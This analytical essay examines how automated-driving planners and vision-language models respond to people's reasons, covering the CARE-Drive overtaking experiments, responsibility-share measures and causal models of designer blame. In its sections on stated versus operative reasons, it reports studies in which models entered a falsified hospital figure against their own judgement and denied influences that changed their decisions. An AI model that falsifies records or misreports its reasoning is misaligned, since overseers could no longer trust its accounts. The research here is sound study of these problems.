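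The alarm identifies a dissatisfied person but doesn't determine how to respond, and the researchers leave the choice between alternatives to future work. The remedy they describe is to relax the traffic rule, which would make little sense if the policymaker were the dissatisfied person. This can hardly happen with their settings, because a car in the middle of a 3.5-metre-wide opposite lane is 1.75 metres over the line, which gives the policymaker a score of 0.705, just above the threshold.

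The cyclist's alarm has the opposite problem, because the score falls below 0.7 whenever the car comes within about 6.2 metres, as it must when passing on a 7-metre road. Applied literally, the rule would require another plan while the car was beside the cyclist. A practical version would need to specify which alarms can wait until the car has finished overtaking.

The simulation also fits poorly with the guidelines from the interviews. The car broke the law when the *driver's* score fell too low. The cyclist may have benefited as well, but a supervisor that followed the third guideline would have to check for that benefit before allowing the car to cross the line.

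### Where the weights come from

Suryana and colleagues use equal weights for simplicity and acknowledge that their method does not establish which weights are ethically appropriate. The interviews offer some guidance, but a ranking gives only an order, so an engineer cannot tell from twelve first places for the cyclist whether the cyclist should count twice or ten times as much as the driver.

The difference can change the decision. In the example, if the cyclist has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, the large gap scores higher than the small gap, at 0.937 against 0.934. These scores leave out the balance factor, which is the same for both.

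Equal weights also involve an implicit judgement about how metres compare with seconds, because the formulas use the same constant, 0.2, for both. At any given moment, driving down the middle of the wrong lane therefore lowers the policymaker's score as much as waiting 1.75 seconds beyond the 10-second limit lowers the driver's. Nothing in the interviews supports treating the two as equivalent.

The shape of a formula can also change the ranking. The researchers note that a police officer might regard compliance as a yes-or-no matter. If the policymaker's score were 0 whenever the car was over the line, all three overtakes would average 0.80 for the policymaker. With equal weights, the large gap would then beat the small one by 0.903 to 0.891, because it would give the cyclist more room without lowering the policymaker's score any further.

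The balance factor is supposed to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It is

B = (1 − D) × the smallest of (wᵢ / wᵢ*),

where D measures how far the weights are from an ideal distribution w*, usually an equal one. B depends on the weights but not on the path, so for any fixed set of weights it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 0.01 and the same path would win with or without B. At exactly 0, every path scores 0 and the method cannot choose. The factor could serve as a warning about a set of weights, but it does not protect the cyclist when the car selects a path.

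### Losses that an average hides

The small-gap overtake scores highest, at 0.955, although the cyclist's score is only 0.37 while the car is alongside. Averaging over people hides part of that loss, and averaging over time hides more. If the plan lasted 60 seconds instead of 20, with the car still alongside for 4 seconds, the cyclist's average would be 0.96, though the pass would be just as frightening. Even a distance of zero gives the cyclist a momentary score of 0.20, so the method relies on the planner to exclude collisions beforehand.

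The 2020 equations have the same weakness, since they allow saved time to offset danger. The experts, however, regarded safety as non-negotiable, and efficiency and comfort as benefits to pursue only if the manoeuvre was safe. A weighted sum alone cannot represent this priority.

An alternative is to judge each path by the lowest score it gets from any of the three people at any moment. In the example this gives 0.37 for the small gap, 0.45 for the medium, 0.55 for the large and 0.03 for following, so the large gap scores highest. Suryana allows for other ways of combining scores over time, and the supervisor already uses the lowest score among the three people. It seems inconsistent for one person's low score to trigger a search that then selects a path by its average. The drawback is that a brief dip would count as much as a long one, but that is probably the better error to make when a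 cyclist's safety is at stake.

### Matching reasons and responding to them

Suppose the car drops back to 13 metres behind the cyclist and stays there. It is in its lane, so the policymaker's score is 1. The cyclist's and driver's scores are also 1, because the car is farther back than their limits of 8 and 12 metres. The total is 1.000, the maximum and higher than for any overtake, so the supervisor never raises an alarm. But the driver is still travelling at 5 km/h and will miss the meeting.

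The driver's formula judges lost time by how closely the car follows others, so it misses time lost when the car leaves a larger gap. Comparing the journey with one on an empty road would fix this fault. The example also illustrates a more general problem, because a car programmed only to stay 13 metres behind everything would get the same perfect score without any information about what people want.

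Tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, and a high score for one path cannot show that it does. The selection rule comes closer to meeting this requirement, because changing the weights can change the path it selects. In that sense the planner responds to what its designers enter, but not to the driver's actual situation. The same formula applies to someone with an urgent meeting and someone out for a leisurely drive until somebody changes the 10-second limit.

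Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the scores to assess a car's planned behaviour without seeing its source code, and that one could infer from a path the weights that might have produced it. But many sets of weights produce the same path, and a planner that uses no weights might too. A regulator would learn more by repeating the scene with one reason changed, for example by having the driver tell the car there is no hurry, and checking whether the car still crosses the line. The group's CARE-Drive study makes a similar comparison with an AI model.

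## Testing whether a vision-language model responds to stated reasons

An engineer can inspect the scores that a planner gives to candidate paths. A *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can respond to a picture of the road with only the word "overtake". Suryana and colleagues designed CARE-Drive to test such models from the outside by changing the input, asking for a decision many times and counting the answers.

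### The same scene with and without reasons

The model receives a simulated image of the cyclist scene, seen from the driver's seat, and a written description. The description gives the cyclist's speed (13 km/h), the gap (10 metres), how long the car has been following, and whether there is an oncoming car or a vehicle behind. The instructions give the model the role of an automated vehicle's decision-making component and a choice between overtaking and staying behind.

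Another version of the prompt adds the 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews, written as a policy. Under this policy, avoiding physical harm always comes first, and the model has to weigh the other reasons against each other using principles in the text.

Before varying the traffic, the researchers looked for a model and prompt style that reliably produced a reference decision in a calibration scene. In this scene, the opposite lane is empty and the car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. The reference decision is to overtake. Suryana and colleagues attribute this decision to a clear majority of experts, although only some of the 18 interviewees had said what the car should do.

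They tried three OpenAI models from 2025 and two ways of structuring the model's thinking. *Chain-of-thought* prompts ask it to reason step by step, and *tree-of-thought* prompts ask it to work through the benefits and risks of each option. Because the answers vary from run to run, they ran each combination 30 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the model overtook:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
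|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, any style of thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons only | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons and chain-of-thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons and tree-of-thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model ever crossed the line. With the reasons and structured thinking, GPT-4.1 crossed it every time.

The perfect scores come from a search for the prompts that produced the most overtaking, so they don't show how language models respond to reasons in general. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they selected for agreement with the experts, not for the quality of the reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) finds that people and models can agree on a moral verdict for different reasons. Models often treated everyday wrongdoing as a matter of politeness or boundaries, while people were more likely to mention trust, truthfulness or a broken promise.

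### Counts that do not fully agree

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 in two more scenes, with either no limit on its explanation or a request for only a few sentences. With the tree-of-thought prompt, it overtook in these shares of 30 runs:

| Scene | No limit | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty opposite lane | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Empty opposite lane, vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

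The top row repeats the calibration scene, where the model had overtaken in all 30 runs, but the rates in this row are 77% and 97%. The article's methods section gives no limit on explanations during calibration, while its results section describes them as a few sentences long. They were probably short, because the 97% rate for short explanations differs from the calibration result by only one run. A model that overtakes 77% of the time, the rate with unlimited explanations, would do so 30 times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts.

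With no limit, the model overtook more often when a car was coming than when the opposite lane was empty, though the difference is only five runs and could be chance. The researchers count the 93% as agreement with the experts and use it to justify choosing tree-of-thought. But the experts were judging a road with an empty opposite lane, so their view doesn't settle what a car should do when another is approaching.

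### 3,600 decisions with an oncoming car

In the main experiment, the image always contains an oncoming car and the prompt always contains the 13 reasons. The researchers varied five things:

- the time to collision with the oncoming car, measured while the automated car is in the opposite lane (1.7, 3.4, 5.1, 6.8 or 8.5 seconds);
- whether there is a vehicle behind;
- whether the passenger is in a hurry;
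- the time spent following the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds);
- whether the explanation has a length limit.

This is a *full-factorial* design, meaning that it includes all 120 combinations. The model ran 30 times on each, making 3,600 decisions in total.

Suryana and colleagues summarised the decisions with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of overtaking (the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind). An odds ratio of 2 means that a change in a factor doubles the odds.

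| Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Time to collision of 8.5 seconds instead of 1.7 | 20.4 |
| Vehicle behind | 3.8 |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 |
| Following for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 0.95 |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 |

All of these effects are statistically clear except that of following time, which the data cannot distinguish from no effect.

The fitted equation is

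ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L,

where p is the probability of overtaking. T is the time to collision and F the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B, U and L are 1 if there is a vehicle behind, an urgent passenger or a limit on the explanation, and 0 otherwise. L = 1 therefore means the *short* explanation, although one of the article's tables labels it "Explanation present".

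Suppose the gap is the largest in the experiment, there is a vehicle behind, and F, U and L are all 0. The right-hand side is

−1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330 = 2.392,

so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.392)), or about 0.92. Asking for a short explanation subtracts 4.184. The total falls to −1.792 and the probability to about 0.14, with nothing on the road having changed.

The equation does not match all of the model's behaviour. At 1.7 seconds with no limit on the explanation, it gives a 12% chance of overtaking with nobody behind and no hurry, but the model almost never overtook in that case. After 18 or 24 seconds behind the cyclist, overtaking sometimes became less common as the gap widened beyond the middle of the range, which the equation cannot represent because it gives each factor one fixed effect.

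### Why the length of the answer matters

The limit on how many sentences the software writes has a larger effect than any fact about the traffic. Yet it is nobody's reason for or against overtaking, since the cyclist, the passenger and the legislature have no interest in the length of the output.

Short answers do not always make the model more cautious. On the empty road, it overtook in 97% of runs with short answers and 77% with long ones. The large negative effect applies to the main experiment, where a car is always approaching. With short answers, the model roughly follows a simple rule of passing only if the opposite lane is empty and nobody is behind, whereas with long answers it takes the size of the gap into account. Many people might prefer the simple rule in a car, but a model that follows it responds to less of the situation.

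Unlimited answers took 17 to 20 seconds on average and short ones 4 to 6, so engineers have a good reason to limit the length. Suryana and colleagues did so when they connected the model to a moving car in a simulator. The car overtook when the lane was empty and waited when another car was coming. But most of the evidence that GPT-4.1 responds to the size of the gap comes from long answers, which are too slow for driving. The model should therefore be tested again whenever the length limit changes, as it should after a software update.

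Other experiments also suggest that how much a model writes can affect its choice. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. In general, the longer the models deliberated, the more often they recommended honesty. The researchers then removed the final decision from the written reasoning and asked another model to guess it. The guesses were about 97% accurate for honest decisions but only 53% accurate, barely better than chance, for deceptive ones, so something other than the written arguments was contributing to the result.

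But longer deliberation doesn't always lead to better choices. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models which option was right for a character in a story, and separately had them act as that character. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save her job by recording an average waiting time of 29 minutes instead of 38. The model OLMo-3 judged the honest figure right but entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Reasoning about the stakes before acting made this less common. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, this reasoning pushed OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

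### Prompts, facts and reasons

CARE-Drive's results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- the prompt changes the model's decisions;
- the decisions follow the facts of the traffic;
- the decisions follow people's reasons.

There is strong evidence that the prompt changes decisions. GPT-4.1 went from 0 overtakes to 20 when the researchers added the reasons and changed nothing else. Suryana and colleagues write in their abstract of assessing whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but later say that they do not claim a causal relationship. They could claim one for the text as a whole, because they set it by hand and the decisions changed, but they are right to be cautious about the individual reasons, because all 13 always appeared together and any one of them could have caused most of the change. Under the policy, the model also has to weigh legality against efficiency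 and comfort, which comes close to giving it permission to cross the line, although the researchers call the policy neutral about the outcome. A good check would be to rewrite the policy so that traffic law ranks just below safety, and see whether the overtaking stops.

Evidence that decisions follow the facts is mixed. A larger gap made overtaking more likely, as it should. A vehicle behind also made overtaking more likely in the main experiment, where another car was coming, but much less likely on the empty road, where the rate fell from 77% to 40% with long answers. Either effect could make sense on its own, since a driver behind adds pressure to get moving but might also pull out to overtake. But it is hard to see why that pressure should matter more when another car is coming, and this pattern would be difficult to explain in the interview that Fischer and Ravizza imagined.

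The experiment could not test the effect of following time fairly. The researchers set the cyclist's discomfort to begin at 10 seconds and the driver's impatience at 15, but the shortest following time they tested was 12 seconds. The cyclist was therefore uncomfortable in all 120 combinations.

Responding to the facts also means ignoring the irrelevant ones, and CARE-Drive includes no irrelevant factors, such as the colour of the oncoming car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does include them. It separates things that currently affect the car, such as a green light, from those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and from those that don't matter, such as a parked van. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions about cause and effect correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well were no more likely than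 the others to plan good paths when the prompt described a change to the scene. Some hardly altered their path and others overreacted.

The claim about people's reasons has the least support. The passenger's hurry is the only personal reason that varies, and it made overtaking less likely, even though being late is not a reason to stay behind. Ignoring the hurry would have been defensible, because the interviews suggested that a car should not break the law just for its passengers' convenience. The main experiment also has no version without the 13 reasons, so it cannot establish whether they made the model more sensitive to the gap. GPT-4.1 might respond to the gap in much the same way if a single sentence told it that it may cross when safe.

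Suryana and colleagues confirmed that all 360 explanations from the three scenes acknowledged that crossing the line is illegal. This rules out ignorance of the law as a cause of the overtaking, but a model can mention a reason without giving it any weight.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

An *operative* reason is one that affects the choice, whether or not the model mentions it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared operative reasons with stated ones using the same statistical method as CARE-Drive. The models chose between, for example, two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression on earlier choices estimated how much each attribute influenced the choice.

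The regression predicted new choices correctly 80.4% of the time, so the models were far from choosing at random. But the attribute that a model named matched the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the two attributes had similar estimated influence. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two differed and removed the information about each attribute in turn. Removing the attribute that the regression ranked highest changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36%. The stated reasons had some influence, but the models' past choices were a better guide to what affected their decisions. This supports CARE-Drive's approach of counting decisions instead of relying on explanations.

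Models can also fail to report an influence that should not be there. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) swapped the genders of two people in a dilemma and left everything else the same. This changed about 8% of decisions on average across seven models. When asked in the prompt whether gender had affected the choice, the models often said it had not, even when the decision had changed.

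On moral questions more broadly, what models say only partly matches what they choose. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found a fairly strong association between models' justifications and their choices across 13 models, but some models regularly gave high-minded justifications that did not fit their choices. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models endorsed with the advice they then gave. In three of four models, the match was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

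The closest follow-up to CARE-Drive studies models that write a short justification and then output a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the justification, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the camera images the same. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement that a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

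Of the four models, Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a change in the justification's meaning, but its largest response was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car's path should depend heavily on what its cameras show. The edit still shifted the end of the path by about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is a large difference when passing a cyclist. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the justification or replacing it with filler had almost five times as much effect as changing its meaning.

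Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited paths went in the direction the justification described. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155. The measure uses the path's endpoint, so it may record a mismatch when a car moves right around a lorry and then returns. Even so, AutoVLA's justifications matched its paths much more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, although its paths depended less on what the justifications meant. Perhaps its justifications and paths both follow from the same images and route instructions. A regulator who checked only whether explanations agreed with behaviour would rate AutoVLA highly but learn little about what controls it.

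Tracking concerns what the car does, so a misleading explanation is not in itself a failure of tracking. A car could respond well to people's reasons and still describe them badly. Misleading explanations are more likely to weaken tracing, because a driver or engineer who relies on them will misunderstand the system.

### What a new test should include

CARE-Drive used GPT-4.1, which was already out of date when the paper appeared. Suryana and colleagues say they left out GPT-5.2 because of cost and access. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on a newer model, and the results might well be different. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at identifying which changes to a text would alter their own decisions. It also reports that giving models a rationale to follow can make their explanations look more human but less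 faithful, so more convincing answers from a newer model would not be enough to show that it responds to the stated reasons.

A rerun could keep the 120 traffic situations and add a version of each without the 13 reasons, for a total of 7,200 decisions. Changing one reason at a time would be even more useful. For example, the prompt could state that the cyclist has waved the car past or that the passenger is not in a hurry, and the testers could decide beforehand which way each change should move the decision. They should also add a sentence that should not affect the decision, and run every test with the answer length the car would use on the road.

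## Measuring the human's part: an entropy ratio and driver studies

CARE-Drive counts a machine's decisions to find out what it responds to, while other researchers study the person working with the machine. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate how much of an outcome comes from the human alone. They assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have at least some causal responsibility. Their measure uses probabilities that researchers can predict or observe, whereas the evaluation cascade relies on assessors' scores.

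### A share between 0 and 1

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If the possible values of Z have probabilities p, then

H(Z) = −Σ p × log₂ p.

The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Let Z be the action that the human and machine together carry out, and let Y be everything the machine contributed, such as its measurements and its recommendation. The human's share is

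share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The share is 0 if the machine's output determines the action, since no uncertainty remains. Article 36's operator, who presses the fire button every time a light comes on, is an example. The share is 1 if the action is statistically independent of the machine's output.

Suppose an accurate alarm recommends stopping a car in half of all cases and continuing in the other half, and a remote operator follows it 999 times out of 1,000. Without knowing the alarm's output, we would find her action as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) = 1. Once we know it,

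H(Z | Y) = −0.999 × log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 = 0.011,

so her share is about 1%. It rises quickly if she follows the alarm less often, to 8% if she follows it 99% of the time and 47% if she follows it 90% of the time.

The alarm's accuracy gives the operator a good reason to follow it, although accuracy does not appear in the formula. Douer and Meyer predict her share by treating the human and the machine as two detectors that look at different evidence. They assume that the operator is rational, knows the machine's error rates and wants the same results as its designers. Each detector's *sensitivity* measures how well it separates real targets from things that resemble them. In Douer and Meyer's example, her share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it is more than three times hers. If she weighs false alarms against misses very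 differently from the designers, her share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the machine is much better, because its recommendations serve a different goal from hers.

The share is the same whether the operator must approve each action or only stop the bad ones. In both cases she has the same information and makes the final decision, and the model ignores how much time she has.

A high share means that the operator acts independently of the machine, which is not the same as being in control. An operator who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. An expert who judged every case correctly by herself would have a share of 0 if the machine was also always right, even though she would have made the same decisions without it. The formula also treats the operator and the machine differently. The operator's final choice determines the action, so the same calculation in reverse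 would give the machine a share of 0.

### Laboratory tests

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 90 students in two experiments. The students played quality inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle came from a group of shorter, intact items or longer, defective ones. A classification system helped them by showing a red or green signal. The experiments used a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The researchers made the task easier or harder by changing how much the two groups overlapped.

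| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The overcautious system caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items. Participants relied on it much less, as the model predicted.

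Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, but the model underestimated the human share by more than 30 percentage points when weak participants used a strong system with the same priorities as theirs. This condition is the most like a person supervising a machine that outperforms her. The participants' share was higher than predicted because they overestimated their own ability and overrode good advice. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by following the signal every time.

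Participants also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, though they seemed to depend more on how good the system appeared than on what the participants had contributed.

Douer and Meyer also asked participants whether a human using the system "remains responsible" for the classification. After rescaling the answers, they found that participants judged another person much as they judged themselves. In the original ratings from the first experiment, however, weak participants with the strong system rated their own contribution 2.5 and another person's responsibility 4.3. The questions were worded differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but people may well think that someone can be responsible for a result while contributing little to it.

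These were simple tasks with immediate feedback, and most participants studied engineering. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another demonstration of the model, also used simple automation and only one type of failure.

### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions cannot settle whether an operator acted badly in one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, add two measures for single events. The first is the human's share in the information behind the decision:

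D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, human)].

D is the distance between two probability estimates. The estimate "Both" uses all the evidence, a second uses only the machine's evidence, and a third uses only the human's.

In their example, a system correctly warns of a signal, but the operator's own observation points strongly to noise. The probability of a signal is 72% given the system's evidence alone, 1% given hers alone and 8% given both. The combined estimate is much closer to hers, so her share in the information is 79%. She rejects the correct warning.

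The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator knew:

e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action).

Rejecting the warning had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. Her choice to reject it was the best one available, so it scores 1 despite the bad result. Accepting would have scored almost 0.

The second measure depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff in the example by 100 would leave the decision unchanged, but it would shrink the difference between the two actions from 16 to 0.16 and give accepting a score of 0.85. An investigator can still use the formula to identify the best action, but the scores of the other actions mean little unless the scale is justified.

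These measures come closer to tracing than the average share does, because they are based on what the operator could have concluded at the time. But calculating them requires assuming that she knows the machine's error rates. Tracing depends on that kind of understanding, and a causal share cannot show whether she has it. An operator who understands an excellent alarm may follow it every time and have a share of 0, while one who misunderstands it may ignore it and have a share of 1.

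### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Driver studies ask people directly about their experience. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, used interviews with 99 people who were testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. A program searched the transcripts for remarks that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, close to words like "safe" or "trust". The researchers then judged from each remark whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Added up over four driving tasks, the numbers of remarks were:

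| Driver's impression | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Tracking and feeling safe usually went together, but in 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe, the car had not followed the driver's reasons. Some drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car knew better. One driver was impressed when it moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Suryana and colleagues count this as a failure to track, although on the proximity scale the car may have served the driver's plan to arrive sooner but not his immediate intention.

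The link between tracking and feeling safe comes partly from the method, because the researchers judged both from the same remarks. Someone explaining why a car felt unsafe will rarely say that it did what they wanted. The researchers recommended adding data from the cars.

### Twenty-four drivers in a simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* adds such data, though from a simulator. The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and steered along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. Each driver completed one manual trial and eight with automated steering, four in each of two modes:

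- In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel all the time.
- In *traded control*, the automation lets go when the driver applies enough force, and gradually takes over again after the driver has stopped for more than a second.

In every automated trial, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. The researchers had warned the drivers that they would need to intervene when the car behaved unsafely.

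After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered whether drivers had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether driver and car worked together, and whether drivers felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements including reaction time, the force on the wheel, how often drivers took over, how smooth the path was, and *conflict*, meaning how strongly the driver and the automation steered against each other.

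The researchers had predicted 15 links between measurements and ratings, and confirmed one. The more conflict there was, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers who reacted later to the failure also reported more control, which was statistically significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 15 tests, this result could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes drivers more aware of their own steering.

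The researchers acknowledge that drivers may feel in control when their real ability to influence the outcome is limited. For example, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a driver who reacts half a second later has less room to avoid the motorcyclist, however much in control she feels.

The confirmed link should also be interpreted carefully. The car followed a prerecorded path, so it could not understand or adapt to any driver's intentions. Drivers felt understood when the path happened to suit them and the wheel resisted less. A manufacturer could probably raise this rating by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the car's plans any more responsive. The vehicle as a whole responded to the driver's reasons only because she could steer it herself.

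Shared control did better overall. Drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also felt more in control. The researchers identified the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may partly explain the difference in reaction time.

To assess tracking, the study measures disagreement between driver and car at the steering wheel, which covers the driver's immediate intentions but not her plans or other people's reasons. For tracing, it records whether drivers *felt* they understood the car and were responsible for the driving. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. The researchers suggest that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough to make them accept it, but the study had no comparison group of uninformed drivers.

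### Blame when the operator adds little

Douer and Meyer warn that companies may keep a human in the loop only to satisfy a regulation, and that this person may then be blamed for outcomes she hardly influenced. The warning seems justified. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

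But a low share isn't always an excuse. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI orders a person to hack into bank accounts for money, and the person obeys. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI. Someone who always obeyed such orders would have a share of 0 by Douer and Meyer's formula, yet she would know what she was doing and could refuse.

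It therefore matters why the share is low. Imagine two operators who follow an alarm every time. One sees only the alarm, and the other has a good camera view but never looks at it. Both have a measured share of 0. For a rational operator, the model would also predict 0 in the first case, but it might predict 40% in the second. The first operator could not have done better by trying harder, so any fault is more likely to lie with the people who designed her role or chose to rely on the alarm. The second may be negligent, unless she was poorly trained or had too little time to look, and the model does not account for either possibility.

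If an operator's share is 1%, the remaining 99% measures how well the machine's output predicts the action. It does not measure what any designer knew, so it is not the designers' share of the blame. The operator's sense of responsibility is not enough for tracing either, because the simulator results suggest that people may accept responsibility simply because someone has told them it is theirs. Designers can calculate the predicted share before anyone takes the job, so they have little excuse for giving an operator formal responsibility but almost no influence.

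## Tracing harm to designers with causal models

Whether a harm traces to a system's designers depends on what their choices caused and what they knew or should have known at the time. Philosophers usually require both control and adequate awareness for responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A structural causal model can represent the designers' choices and, with probabilities added, their awareness of the risk.

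Suppose a designer releases a driving system in one town after too little testing at night. During the first year, a car using the system comes upon one pedestrian in the road after dark. The variables are:

- T = 1 if the designer completed the night tests and fixed the faults they revealed;
- R = 1 if she released the system;
- H = 0, 1 or 2 if the pedestrian is easy, hard or almost impossible to detect;
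- D = 1 if the car detects the pedestrian in time;
- A = 1 if the driver is paying attention;
- C = 1 if the car hits the pedestrian.

The equations are

D = 1 if H ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

C = R × (1 − D) × (1 − A).

The untested system detects only easy pedestrians, and the tested one also detects hard ones. An attentive driver always brakes in time. All the numbers for this designer are invented. H is 0 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.075 and 2 with probability 0.025, and the driver is inattentive 20% of the time. The probability of a collision is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 without the tests and 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005 with them.

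### Actual causation

Suppose the designer skipped the tests, the car was released anyway, and it hit a hard-to-detect pedestrian while the driver was looking at a phone. If the designer had completed the tests, the car would have stopped, so skipping them was a cause of the collision. The release and the driver's inattention were also causes, since changing either would have prevented the collision. If the pedestrian had instead been almost impossible to detect, completing the tests would not have prevented the collision, so skipping them would not have been a cause, though it would have been just as careless.

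This simple test fails when there is a backup. Imagine that a manager would have released the same untested system if the designer had refused to approve it. The collision would have happened anyway, yet it seems wrong to conclude that her approval did not cause it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* deals with such cases by holding some facts fixed. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

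- both of them happened;
- the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and some set of other variables, possibly empty, had kept their actual values;
- the event contains no superfluous parts.

The manager did not step in. If we hold that fixed and remove the designer's approval, nobody releases the system, so her approval was a cause.

### The degree of blameworthiness

Causation alone does not settle how much blame someone deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an action a with each alternative a′ that the agent could have taken:

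δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)).

They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost more. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we do not usually blame him for it. If c is the cost of an action, its degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

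and its overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. Whoever builds the model chooses N, which must be greater than the cost of every action. The larger N is, the less cost matters.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost as lost utility, but money will do for the designer. If the tests cost €2 million and N is €10 million, her degree of blameworthiness for skipping them is

(0.02 − 0.005) × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.012.

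A degree of 0.012 is very low on a scale from 0 to 1, even though she made a collision four times as likely, because the formula uses the absolute difference in risk. The formula is also based only on the moment of decision, so the degree is the same whether the pedestrian was easy or impossible to detect, and even if nobody got hurt.

The formula does not include the severity of the harm. American courts consider severity when they use the Hand formula, which *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes. Under this rule, conduct is negligent if the expected harm exceeds the cost of avoiding it. If a collision counts as a loss of €10 million, the tests would save an expected €150,000 in one town, far less than they cost. But the company pays for the tests only once, so they would be worth the cost for a release in 14 towns.

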